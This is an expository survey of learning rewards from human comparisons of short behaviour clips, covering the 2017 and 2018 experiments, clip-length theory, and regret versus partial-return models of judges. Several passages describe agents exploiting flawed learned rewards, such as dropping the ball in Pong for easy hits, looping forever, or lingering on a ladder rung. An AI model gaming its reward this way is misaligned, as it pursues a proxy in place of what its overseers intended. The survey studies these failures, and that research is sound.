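Ibarz and colleagues extended the method to nine Atari games and let the agent begin by imitating an expert's recorded play. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it receives any reward. Adding demonstrations let the agent learn both games and, across the experiments, typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

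Their contractors received the same instruction as in 2017, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but did not quite follow it. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The learned reward then sometimes favoured dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Judges also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. Rewarding progress in this way had helped in Enduro.

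Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes. When the researchers added mistakes at those rates to synthetic labels, performance barely dropped in most games, though it did drop in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes therefore explain only part of the performance gap between training on human labels and training on synthetic ones. Some of the gap arose because human labelers wanted something other than a high game score.

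Even with error-free labels, the learned reward missed part of the game's real reward. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air, but the 2018 agents never learned to surface. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the agents gained more from the extra time shooting enemies than they lost from the penalty. The comparisons also failed to capture how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting. The agents scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the real score.

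Matthew Rahtz, a programmer, reproduced the 2017 paper as a side project and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). The project took eight months instead of the expected three, and about $850 of computing. One fault in the normalisation of the data delayed it by a couple of months, partly because the reward network still predicted preferences accurately. On the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, settings that had seemed reliable worked in only one run out of three. Given that variation between runs, the 2017 paper's single run per task with human feedback is a weak basis for comparison.

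Rahtz's published reproduction trains an agent to play Pong from synthetic labels, and one to stay level with other cars in Enduro from human labels, in about two and a half hours. It uses one reward network, randomly chosen pairs, a constant rate of questions and no allowance for random answers, so the refinements it leaves out were not essential on these tasks. The Enduro labels, as Rahtz points out, covered nearly every position a car could take on the track, so the network may have memorised examples more than it learned a general rule.

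### What later methods kept

Robotics researchers still used the 2017 reward network in 2026. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) treats this small network, which scores one step at a time, as the standard design. It tests the network on simulated robots, including Hopper and Ant, with 50-step clips. In these tests, programs rate each clip good or bad instead of comparing two clips. In other work, pretrained AI models have replaced people in making the comparisons, a change that *MAPL* (2026) attributes to the effort that human labels require.

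Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, also use pairs of clips and the Bradley–Terry loss, but they object that the 2017 method trains its network on sums over clips and then uses its output for single steps. Many ways of dividing a clip's total among its steps fit the same labels equally well, so the reward for any one step is partly arbitrary. They update the policy on whole clips instead, and with synthetic labels this beat earlier methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. As in the test that produced the endless Pong rallies, the labels are fixed, but *PAWS* keeps the new policy close to the behaviour in the data.

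Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, do not learn a reward. Their algorithm collects several answers about each pair of clips and converts the share favoring the first clip into an estimated difference in value by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula. It then adjusts the policy directly. They note that many methods, including those for language models, still fit a reward model to comparisons first, as Christiano and colleagues did.

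## How long the clips should be

In the 2017 experiments, the agents' effective horizons (200 steps for the robots, 100 for Atari) were several times as long as the clips, so the agents had to account for consequences beyond the end of any clip. This can work because the judge only has to provide evidence about the reward at each step, and the learning algorithm adds up the rewards over the longer horizon.

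### How short clips can teach a long task

The 2017 paper leaves the reasoning implicit, but it needs four premises:

1. What the judge wants from a whole episode is a total of rewards, one for each step.
2. Her verdict on a clip depends on the total of those same rewards inside the clip.
3. The input to r̂ contains everything that the reward for a step depends on.
4. The comparisons cover the situations the agent will meet, and there are enough of them to tell one step's reward from another's.

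If all four hold, r̂ comes to match the judge's reward at every step, apart from an added constant, which doesn't matter when all episodes have the same length. The algorithm can then add up predicted rewards over as many steps as its discount factor allows, without anyone having to watch a whole episode.

Suppose the judge sees only two-step clips of the robot that needs four steps to cross a room and plug itself in. She prefers a clip of the robot standing still to a clip of two moves, by a gap of 2. Fitting the reward requires this preference, even though it looks wrong for the task, because it shows that a move is worth 1 less than standing still. She prefers a clip of one move followed by plugging in to a clip of two moves, by a gap of 11, so plugging in is worth 11 more than a move. If standing still counts as 0, a move is worth −1 and plugging in is worth 10. An agent with γ = 0.9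 then calculates that crossing the room and plugging in is worth 4.58, although no clip showed more than half of the journey.

Small, steady errors in r̂ add up over time, so short clips are a weak check on errors that matter a lot to an agent with a long horizon. If r̂ overrates one way of walking by 0.01 at every step, the error over a 25-step clip is 0.25. That moves a predicted 50% preference to 56%, a shift that would take many comparisons to detect. For an agent with an effective horizon of 200 steps, the same error per step adds up to 2.

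### When value depends on the whole sequence

Suppose a robot cook should add one pinch of salt to a soup. The salt dissolves, so the camera image looks the same afterwards. In a two-second clip, adding salt looks better than doing nothing, and r̂ learns a positive reward for it. The agent then adds salt at every opportunity. The premise about inputs fails because the right reward depends on earlier pinches that the image doesn't show.

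A judge who watched the whole session would rank adding one pinch above adding none, and adding none above adding ten. A network that scores one step at a time and sums the scores cannot fit both rankings. If a pinch is worth s more than doing nothing, the first ranking requires s > 0 and the second requires 10s < 0. Longer clips would give the judge more information, but they would not help the model fit her rankings.

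Besides using a recurrent network, the designers could include the running total of salt in the observation and show it to the judge. Short clips would then be enough again.

### What the 2017 team found

Christiano and colleagues tested single frames in place of clips and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They ran this test only on the robot tasks, because the Atari reward network needs several consecutive frames as input.

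Full clips cover more behaviour, which probably explains part of the result. Seven hundred pairs of single steps contain 1,400 steps, whereas 700 pairs of full clips contain between 21,000 and 84,000. The trouble people have with still images cannot explain the result, because a program supplied the labels.

Clips also produce fewer ties than single states. Points are rare in some Atari games, so a program that compares two clips often finds no points in either. Christiano and colleagues report that such ties never made up a large majority of their data, because they used clips. For example, if an agent has a 1 in 50 chance of scoring on each step, two single steps will tie at zero 96% of the time, but two 25-step clips will do so only 36% of the time.

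Christiano et al. (2017) found that, with human judges, longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame. Very short clips saved little time because people needed a while to understand the situation. For longer clips, the time people took rose roughly linearly with clip length. Christiano et al. tried to use the shortest clips in this linear range.

To see why that rule is sensible, suppose a judge watches two clips side by side and then needs 2 more seconds to take them in and answer.

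| Clip length | Comparisons per hour | Minutes of video on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1,714 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 seconds | 1,029 | 25.7 |
| 60 seconds | 58 | 58.1 |

Lengthening the clips from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds reduces the number of comparisons by 40% but gives nine times as much video. Lengthening them further, to 60 seconds, eliminates 94% of the remaining comparisons and only about doubles the amount of video.

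This rule does not depend on the discount factor. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds on every task, regardless of the number of steps, which suggests that the researchers chose the length to suit the people watching rather than the agent's horizon.

### More clips or longer clips

In the SP3O paper, Assmus and colleagues analyze the case where the judge can watch only a fixed number of steps, N, for each policy update, so longer clips mean fewer clips. Unlike the judge in the 2017 model, theirs also counts her own estimate of what will follow the clip. That estimate can be wrong by up to ν.

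For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) × √(k log(2/δ)/N) + γᵏ⁻¹ν.

The first term is sampling error, and it grows with clip length k because there are fewer clips to average over. The second term comes from the judge's mistakes about the future. It shrinks as clips get longer, because discounting reduces the weight of whatever she has to guess. The table gives the bound for γ = 0.99, ν = 5 and δ = 0.05.

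| Clip length | Bound with N = 100,000 | Bound with N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 25 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 3.9 |

The bound is lowest for single steps under the smaller budget and for 200-step clips under the larger one. The actual error may be well below the bound, so these numbers are better evidence of the direction of the trade-off than of the best clip length.

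Assmus and colleagues tested this on the simulated Cheetah, in runs of 1,000 steps. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, and averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts.

The budgets called for far more answers than people could supply. At the standard budget, each policy update used 2,250 pairs of 20-step clips, with 50 simulated answers per pair. Over 100 updates, that comes to about 11 million answers, compared with 5,500 for an Atari game in the 2017 paper.

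They also compared learning from clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps with three algorithms that learn from comparisons of whole runs. On each of three robots, at least one clip length gave the best result when runs were longest. The algorithms differ in other ways too, so this is only indirect evidence about clip length.

The bound doesn't apply directly to the 2017 method, which learns a reward that can score later steps. SP3O has no such reward, so its only information about what happens after the clip is the judge's guess.

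### Yes-or-no answers and totals

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut each episode of H steps into m pieces of equal length and assume feedback on every piece. They measure cumulative regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns during training than the best policy would.

In one version of the problem, the feedback on a piece is a yes or a no, and a yes is more likely when the piece's total reward is higher. Liu and colleagues prove that, over enough episodes, every algorithm has some task on which its expected loss is at least in proportion to

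exp(H × r_max/2m) × d√(Km),

where r_max is the largest possible reward for a step, K is the number of episodes and d is the number of features that describe a situation. The guarantee for their own algorithm contains the same exponential factor. For episodes of 20 steps and r_max = 1, the parts of the formula that depend on m are as follows.

| Pieces (m) | Steps per piece | exp(H × r_max/2m) | Same, times √m |
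|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 10 | 148 | 210 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.4 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

Most of the improvement from shortening the clips comes from the first few cuts. Long clips are less informative because their total reward can be so high or low that the answer is almost certain. Suppose the reward per step is either 1 or 1.2, and the agent has to find out which. For a one-step clip, the chance of a yes is 73% if the reward is 1 and 77% if it is 1.2. For a ten-step clip, the chances are 99.995% and 99.999%, and telling those apart takes an enormous number of answers.

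In the other version, the feedback is the piece's total reward plus noise. The loss then grows in proportion to d√(HK), apart from logarithmic factors, however many pieces there are. Finer cuts give more totals, but each total covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, had already found the same contrast for tasks with few enough states to list in a table. They left open whether pieces of unequal length would work better. Liu and colleagues examined this for yes-or-no answers and found that equal pieces gave the best guarantee and that choosing the cuts based on the agent's behaviour brought no substantial benefit.

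These results concern judgments of one clip at a time. Long clips are less of a problem in comparisons, because only the difference between the totals matters. A judge is as uncertain between two clips with totals of 19 and 20 as between two steps worth 0 and 1. The problem returns when the totals differ widely. In the example of the charging robot, a gap of 11 would produce about one contrary answer in 60,000, so the judge's inconsistency would reveal very little about the size of the gap.

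The theory also doesn't account for the effort of answering. Cutting an episode into 20 pieces would require a person to give 20 answers instead of one.

### Experiments that vary the length

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Their method learns a separate reward function for each of several teachers who want different things. In this test, two programs acted as teachers for the simulated Cheetah, one preferring speed and the other saving energy, and each judged 300 comparisons.

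Agents trained on shorter clips learned faster at first but levelled off by about 200,000 training steps, while those trained on 50-step clips overtook the others and kept improving. Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each question matters much more than which clips it shows, since choosing the most uncertain pairs helped only modestly. But 300 questions cover 30,000 steps of behaviour with 50-step clips and only 600 with single steps. The test used one robot and five runs per clip length.

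Taranovic and colleagues instead kept the total number of steps roughly equal across clip lengths. For example, in their tests of PAWS on ten robot-arm tasks, they used 10,000 pairs of 64-step clips or 20,000 pairs of 32-step clips. Their network learns how good each action is compared with the alternatives. They updated the policy with either the network's scores for single steps or its totals for whole clips.

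When they used single-step scores, success dropped sharply as clips grew from one step to about 16 and stayed low for longer clips. Success was much steadier when they used clip totals. This supports their objection to single-step scores and suggests that the assumption that there are enough comparisons to separate the steps can fail in practice.

The clips a judge sees can also differ in length from the stretches of behaviour used to update the policy. Taranovic and colleagues trained a network once, on 500 comparisons of 64-step clips, and then updated the policy with progressively shorter stretches. The success rate fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

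Their data favoured long stretches to some extent, because the clips came from four policies of different skill and so each clip tended to be good or bad throughout. The researchers expect single-step scores to do better when a clip mixes good and bad actions.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that clips of 25 and 200 steps worked about equally well on most tasks with a simulated walking robot. The researchers had expected longer clips to help. They suggest that walking is repetitive, so a short clip already shows most of what matters.

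### Questions, frames and people's time

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study held fixed.

| Study | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Number of comparisons | Full clips beat single steps |
| Adikari and colleagues | Number of comparisons | 50 steps beat 1 and 35 in the end |
| Assmus and colleagues | Number of steps watched | Best length rises with the budget |
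| Taranovic and colleagues | Number of steps, roughly | Single steps are best for step-by-step updates; length matters less for clip-level updates |
| Liu and colleagues | Number of steps watched | Shorter pieces help with yes-or-no answers but not with totals |

If a test fixes the number of comparisons, longer clips provide more footage, and if it fixes the number of steps, shorter clips provide more answers. A person needs time both to watch and to answer, but neither kind of test counts that time, so neither shows which length makes the best use of an hour of judging. The 2017 rule does take judging time into account, but Christiano and colleagues give no figures for how helpfulness or judging time changed with clip length.

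All the later experiments on clip length used programs as judges. Adikari and colleagues also collected labels from people on their own team, who took less than nine seconds for each pair of 50-step clips. Taranovic and colleagues collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people. Neither team varied clip length when people were judging.

Tests that use a program instead of a person to compare clips leave out much of what makes very short clips confusing for people and very long ones hard to judge. The program can identify a situation from a single frame, and it can add up 1,000 rewards as accurately as it can read one, without the tiredness or forgetting that can affect a person watching a long clip.

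People also need clips that differ enough to tell apart. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare clips of simulated robots, and the participants made more mistakes when the clips' total rewards were closer. The study did not vary clip length, but very short clips usually differ less in total reward, so people would probably make more mistakes with them, even when a program makes none.

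If a clip is long, the person watching may start to want something different before it ends. This cannot happen when a program with a fixed reward function judges the clips.

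## Whether people judge the clip or what will follow it

The 2017 method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it, but they may also consider what will happen next. To illustrate, Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. Someone who adds up the rewards in each clip would prefer the first, because it contains no damage. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second.

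### Three ways to score a clip

A judge who looks past the end of a clip needs some idea of how good its final state is. V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward if the agent acts optimally, and Q*(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and acts optimally afterward. The *optimal advantage* of that action is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

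A clip of k steps that ends in state sₖ then has three possible scores:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁

regret = −[A*(s₀, a₀) + … + A*(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁)]

bootstrapped return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁ + V(sₖ)

Christiano and colleagues use partial return, and Knox and colleagues propose regret. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose bootstrapped return. Their V has no star because it stands for the reward the judge expects after the clip, whether or not that expectation is correct. Regret or bootstrapped return can replace the summed rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, with the sign of regret reversed because less regret is better.

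When nothing is random, the values of the states in the middle of a clip cancel out, and regret simplifies to V*(s₀) − (partial return + V*(sₖ)). Suppose that by the end of the first clip, a crash with a reward of −100 can no longer be avoided. In the second clip, the car gets a scrape, with a reward of −5, which was the best it could do. In a third clip, a car on an open road bumps a kerb, with a reward of −1.

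| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape | Bumps a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 | −1 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Bootstrapped return | −100 | −5 | −1 |

Partial return ranks the car that is about to crash highest. Regret ranks the escape highest, because it compares the driving with the best that was possible from the same starting point. Bootstrapped return doesn't account for the starting point, so it ranks the car that was never in danger highest. Regret and bootstrapped return always rank two clips the same way if the clips begin in the same state, nothing is random, and the judge's expectations are correct. But in the 2017 experiments, the two clips in a pair generally began in different states.

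Partial return and regret can also differ because of chance. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues call a model of choice *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons, covering every pair of clips of a given length, are enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the judge's. They prove that partial return can fail to be identifiable in three situations.

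Clip comparisons can fail to determine the best policy when episodes vary in length, because adding a constant to every reward can then change the best policy without changing any comparison. They can also fail when the judge never makes mistakes. The gamble with a prize of 11 or 9 showed this for random outcomes, but it can also happen without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a building at once for a reward of −10 or take a two-step path. The path is better if each step has a reward of −4 and worse if each has a reward of −6. In one-step clips, a step along the path beats leaving at once in both cases, and any two steps along the path tie. Longer clips do not remove the problem, because for any clip length there can be a path one step longer.

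In the third situation, the clips are one step long and the discount factor γ is unknown. The partial return of a single step is r₀, which does not depend on γ. The robot that needs four steps to plug itself in should cross the room if γ = 0.9 and stay put if γ = 0.3. In a one-step clip, moving earns −1 and standing still earns 0, so a judge who goes by partial return favours standing still at either value of γ. A judge who goes by regret favours moving when γ = 0.9 and standing still when γ = 0.3.

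Regret passes the test in all three situations. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, and all others have more. The clips at the top of the judge's ranking therefore contain all the optimal actions and no others. But this proof holds only if the judge can already recognise optimal behaviour, which is often what the agent is supposed to discover.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses partial return, adding up the predicted rewards over each clip, but it also has judges record the reasons for their choices.

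### How people judged a delivery van

To compare the models on real people's answers, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The subjects first drove a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers described these amounts as dollars. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips of the van. After removing "can't tell" answers and people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects.

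The researchers knew the rewards, so they could calculate both scores for every clip and check which predicted the answers better. Regret did, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return, but it still left a lot unexplained. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The losses for regret and partial return correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the subject's actual answer.

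A second test held the gap in partial return between the two clips constant. Subjects tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This is more direct evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends.

Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from these answers. The regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model with sets of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, and both models always produced it with about 180 or more. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

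The subjects could see the whole map and knew that the aim was to maximise the van's earnings, so looking ahead was easy and natural. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what they saw happen. The van study therefore shows that people look ahead in a simple task, but it doesn't show how far the 2017 contractors looked ahead.

This result has influenced how researchers simulate judges. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories instead of labelling short clips by partial return, on the grounds that such labels do not match human judgements. If two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and nothing is random, the one with the higher partial return also has the lower regret.

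### Learning advantage and calling it reward

If people judge by regret, why does a method that assumes partial return work at all? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation:

1. The fitting procedure looks for a function whose sums over clips predict the judge's choices. Nothing in the formula requires this function to be a reward.
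2. A judge who goes by regret chooses according to sums of optimal advantages.
3. The function that best predicts her choices is therefore A*, apart from an added constant, and the procedure learns an approximation of it.
4. The reinforcement learning algorithm treats this approximation as a reward and adds it up over future steps.

The last step does no harm if the advantages are exact, although it seems to count the future twice, since an advantage already includes long-term consequences. The best action in each state scores 0 and any worse action scores less, so the highest possible total is 0. An agent can reach that total only by taking a best action every time, which is also the best behavior under the original reward.

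For the charging robot with γ = 0.9, standing still for one step delays everything that follows and so loses a tenth of the current value. The advantage of standing still is therefore −0.46 at the start and −1 beside the socket. Moving forward and plugging in both have an advantage of 0, so an agent that considered only the immediate advantage would still cross the room. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, agents also learned faster from approximate advantages than from the true reward, because each action's score already indicated whether the action was good.

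Errors in the approximation can be more harmful. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, with no discounting. A step toward the goal has an advantage of 0. A step back has an advantage of −2, because it uses one move and takes another to undo. Going forward and back therefore scores −2. If the learned function is too high by 1.2 everywhere, a step forward scores 1.2 and a step back −0.8, so the loop scores 0.4. The agent can then collect an unlimited total by moving back and forth, whereas reaching the goal would end the rewards. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal this error.

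If the error is in the other direction, every loop has a negative total, and the agent tries to end the episode even in tasks where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues tested this account in 90 small grid worlds, with labels from a program that judged by regret. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75.

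Their partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the end of the episode, with a reward of zero for every extra step. This gives the learned function a fixed reference point and brings the score of the best action in each state closer to zero. The 2017 experiments avoided the problem of a constant error by hiding or removing the ends of episodes. An error that varied from state to state could still have made a loop attractive to the agent.

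Developers of language models usually compare single responses, which are one-step clips, and then train the model as if nothing followed each response, in effect setting γ to 0. Under partial return, this choice is arbitrary, because one-step comparisons contain no information about γ. The advantage interpretation can justify it, because if the learned rewards are exact advantages, the best policies are the same for every γ.

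*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adopts this reading. It accepts that maximising a reward learned from regret-based answers leads to an equivalent optimal policy, although its own method learns a policy directly, without learning a reward.

### When the judge is wrong about the future

The regret model assumes the judge knows how the world works and what the best policy is. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often want an AI system's help because they don't know these things.

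In their example, a robot should reach a treasure as quickly as possible, and each step carries a small penalty. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps toward the treasure. The single step has the higher partial return because it incurs only one penalty. A judge who considers progress would normally choose the two steps. But if she believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right near the treasure, she chooses the step to the left.

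Suppose she is wrong about the grid, while the learner has the true layout and is built to treat her choices as judgments of regret. The learner can then explain her choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge, even though the choice came from her false belief about the grid rather than from a goal there.

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits two functions, a reward r and an expected future value V. The left edge gets a high V and an ordinary reward, and the agent then pursues only r. The fit can separate the two functions because r counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only for the state where the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r then expresses the judge's goals under two main assumptions. The first is that some reward function describes her preferences between complete futures. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she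 prefers the future she imagines following the first to the one she imagines following the second.

They tested this in a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated judges who had the same goal, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both sets of answers, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly three times as many as the 2017 team collected from people for an Atari game. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the judge then expected the same future after each clip and those expectations cancelled out.

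Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner's assumption is wrong. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the judge's goals, given unlimited data and a correct model of how the environment works.

| How the judge chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
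| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption here because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. It does not help when a judge has false beliefs and judges clips by regret, because the advantages she estimates already include the error.

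A judge can also be wrong about the agent's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the judge rewards it, an imperfect driver may go over the edge. They therefore replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the judge thinks the agent will follow. In their experiment, changing what people believed about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

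### Expected value mistaken for reward

The most worrying case in the table is a judge who compares clips by bootstrapped return while the learner assumes partial return, as the 2017 method does. Suppose the charging robot is beside the socket and γ = 0.9. In a one-step clip, plugging in scores 10. Standing still scores 0 now plus 0.9 × 10 for the reward still to come, or 9. The judge correctly prefers plugging in. But if the agent treats these scores as rewards, it never charges, because standing beside the socket earns 9 at every step, for a discounted total of 90, while plugging in earns 10 once.

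Advantages do not have this effect, because they measure the change in prospects. Waiting beside the socket has an advantage of −1, so the agent loses a point for every step it waits there.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that mixing even a little expected value into the reward can cause misalignment. Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt leads to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, M, and leads back to the common state.

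With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the intended cycle earns a true reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because judges like to see the agent there. The agent then earns a learned reward of 5 per step by staying in that state, compared with about 1.03 for the cycle. It therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

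This happens because the agent cannot return to the goal often but can stay indefinitely in a state that is promising but has a low reward of its own. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues' proof covers only the three-state example. The Atari case is their interpretation, but it fits the finding that judges favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising.

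Marklund and Van Roy also cite the 2017 paper as evidence that people's choices reflect anticipated rewards, because the learned reward function assigned value to behaviour that usually led to reward. This is weak evidence, since Christiano and colleagues suggested this pattern to explain a result with synthetic labels, which a program generated using only the rewards inside each clip. The human judges in Enduro are a better example, because they favoured progress toward overtaking.

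Clip length affects how much the learned reward reflects expected value. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people judge by bootstrapped return and compare single transitions from the same state, the learned reward equals the expected value plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, because each clip contains more rewards but still only one final state whose value is counted.

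### Whether training can change how people judge

If the fitting procedure needs judges who ignore the future, perhaps developers can ask people to judge that way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery-van task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, steering some subjects toward judging clips by partial return and others toward judging them by regret.

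In the first experiment, subjects saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it but were not told to use the number. With about 40 people per group, both displays significantly shifted answers toward the corresponding model. This shows that people can be influenced, but developers could not use these displays in practice because calculating the numbers requires the reward they are trying to learn.

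The second experiment taught subjects to calculate one of the scores and use it. With 10 people per group, both kinds of training significantly shifted answers in the intended direction. Regret training also led to better learned rewards, but partial return training led to worse ones, which the researchers attribute to the identifiability problems of partial return. The partial return result contradicts their conclusion that all the training interventions improved the learned rewards.

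Subjects trained on the van then judged clips of a spaceship in a task with different rewards. Only partial return training still had a significant effect on answers, and the answers of subjects who received it fitted partial return less well than untrained subjects' answers fitted regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a new task tired people. Untrained subjects' answers were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for training to improve the fit.

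The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the task with random outcomes, neither of two reworded questions significantly shifted answers toward the model it was meant to favor, and one significantly shifted them toward regret instead.

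Of these tests, the question about immediate outcomes most resembles the 2017 instructions. Its small effect suggests that such instructions make people look ahead less but do not stop them from doing so. Similarly, the contractors in the 2018 Atari study had the same instructions and still valued hitting the ball over scoring points.

### What a short clip says about the long term

A judge sees only the steps in a clip, but she can consider what will follow them. With γ = 0.9, a judge who goes by regret marks down a one-step clip of the charging robot standing still because this delays a reward that is several steps away. Her verdict on a single step then takes the whole task into account. Knox and Stone made a similar argument about the trainers in TAMER.

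The effect of the agent's discount factor depends on what people's verdicts reflect. If they reflect only the rewards inside a clip, the agent needs a long effective horizon to connect its actions with later rewards. If they reflect exact optimal advantages, the horizon doesn't change the best policy. If they reflect bootstrapped returns, a long horizon can make the policy worse, because the agent has more time to collect rewards for being in a promising position.

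*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to text, arguing that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where they imagine it will lead. If so, showing people shorter clips of behaviour can make their judgments depend more on a future they have not seen, and on what they want from that future when they answer.

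## Initial, current and final preferences as targets

The judge that Marklund and Van Roy describe can be wrong about the future, but her goals never change. Carroll and colleagues allow a person's goals to change, including through the agent's actions. The agent's designers must then decide whether it should serve the preferences the person started with, the ones she has at each moment, or the ones she ends up with.

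### Adding the person to the model

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *Dynamic Reward MDP* by adding a set of preference states. At step t, the world is in state sₜ and the person is in preference state θₜ. The agent's action aₜ can affect both, so the transition rule gives the probability of each pair (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁). Each preference state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

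This reward function also scores steps at which the person is in a different preference state. A smoker who wants to quit can decide today how her assistant should respond next month when she craves a cigarette. Next month she may disagree with that decision, and the model includes both evaluations.

The obvious way to treat θ as part of the ordinary state and keep a single reward function is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step. This already makes current preferences the target. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can express any target once someone has chosen it, if the state includes the full history and the agent gets its whole reward at the end. The larger model, which keeps θ separate, is useful for comparing possible targets.

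### Why beliefs count as preferences here

Suppose a woman tells her assistant to stop ordering orange juice. She may have stopped liking the taste, or she may have read that juice damages teeth. In the second case, only her beliefs have changed, not what she wants.

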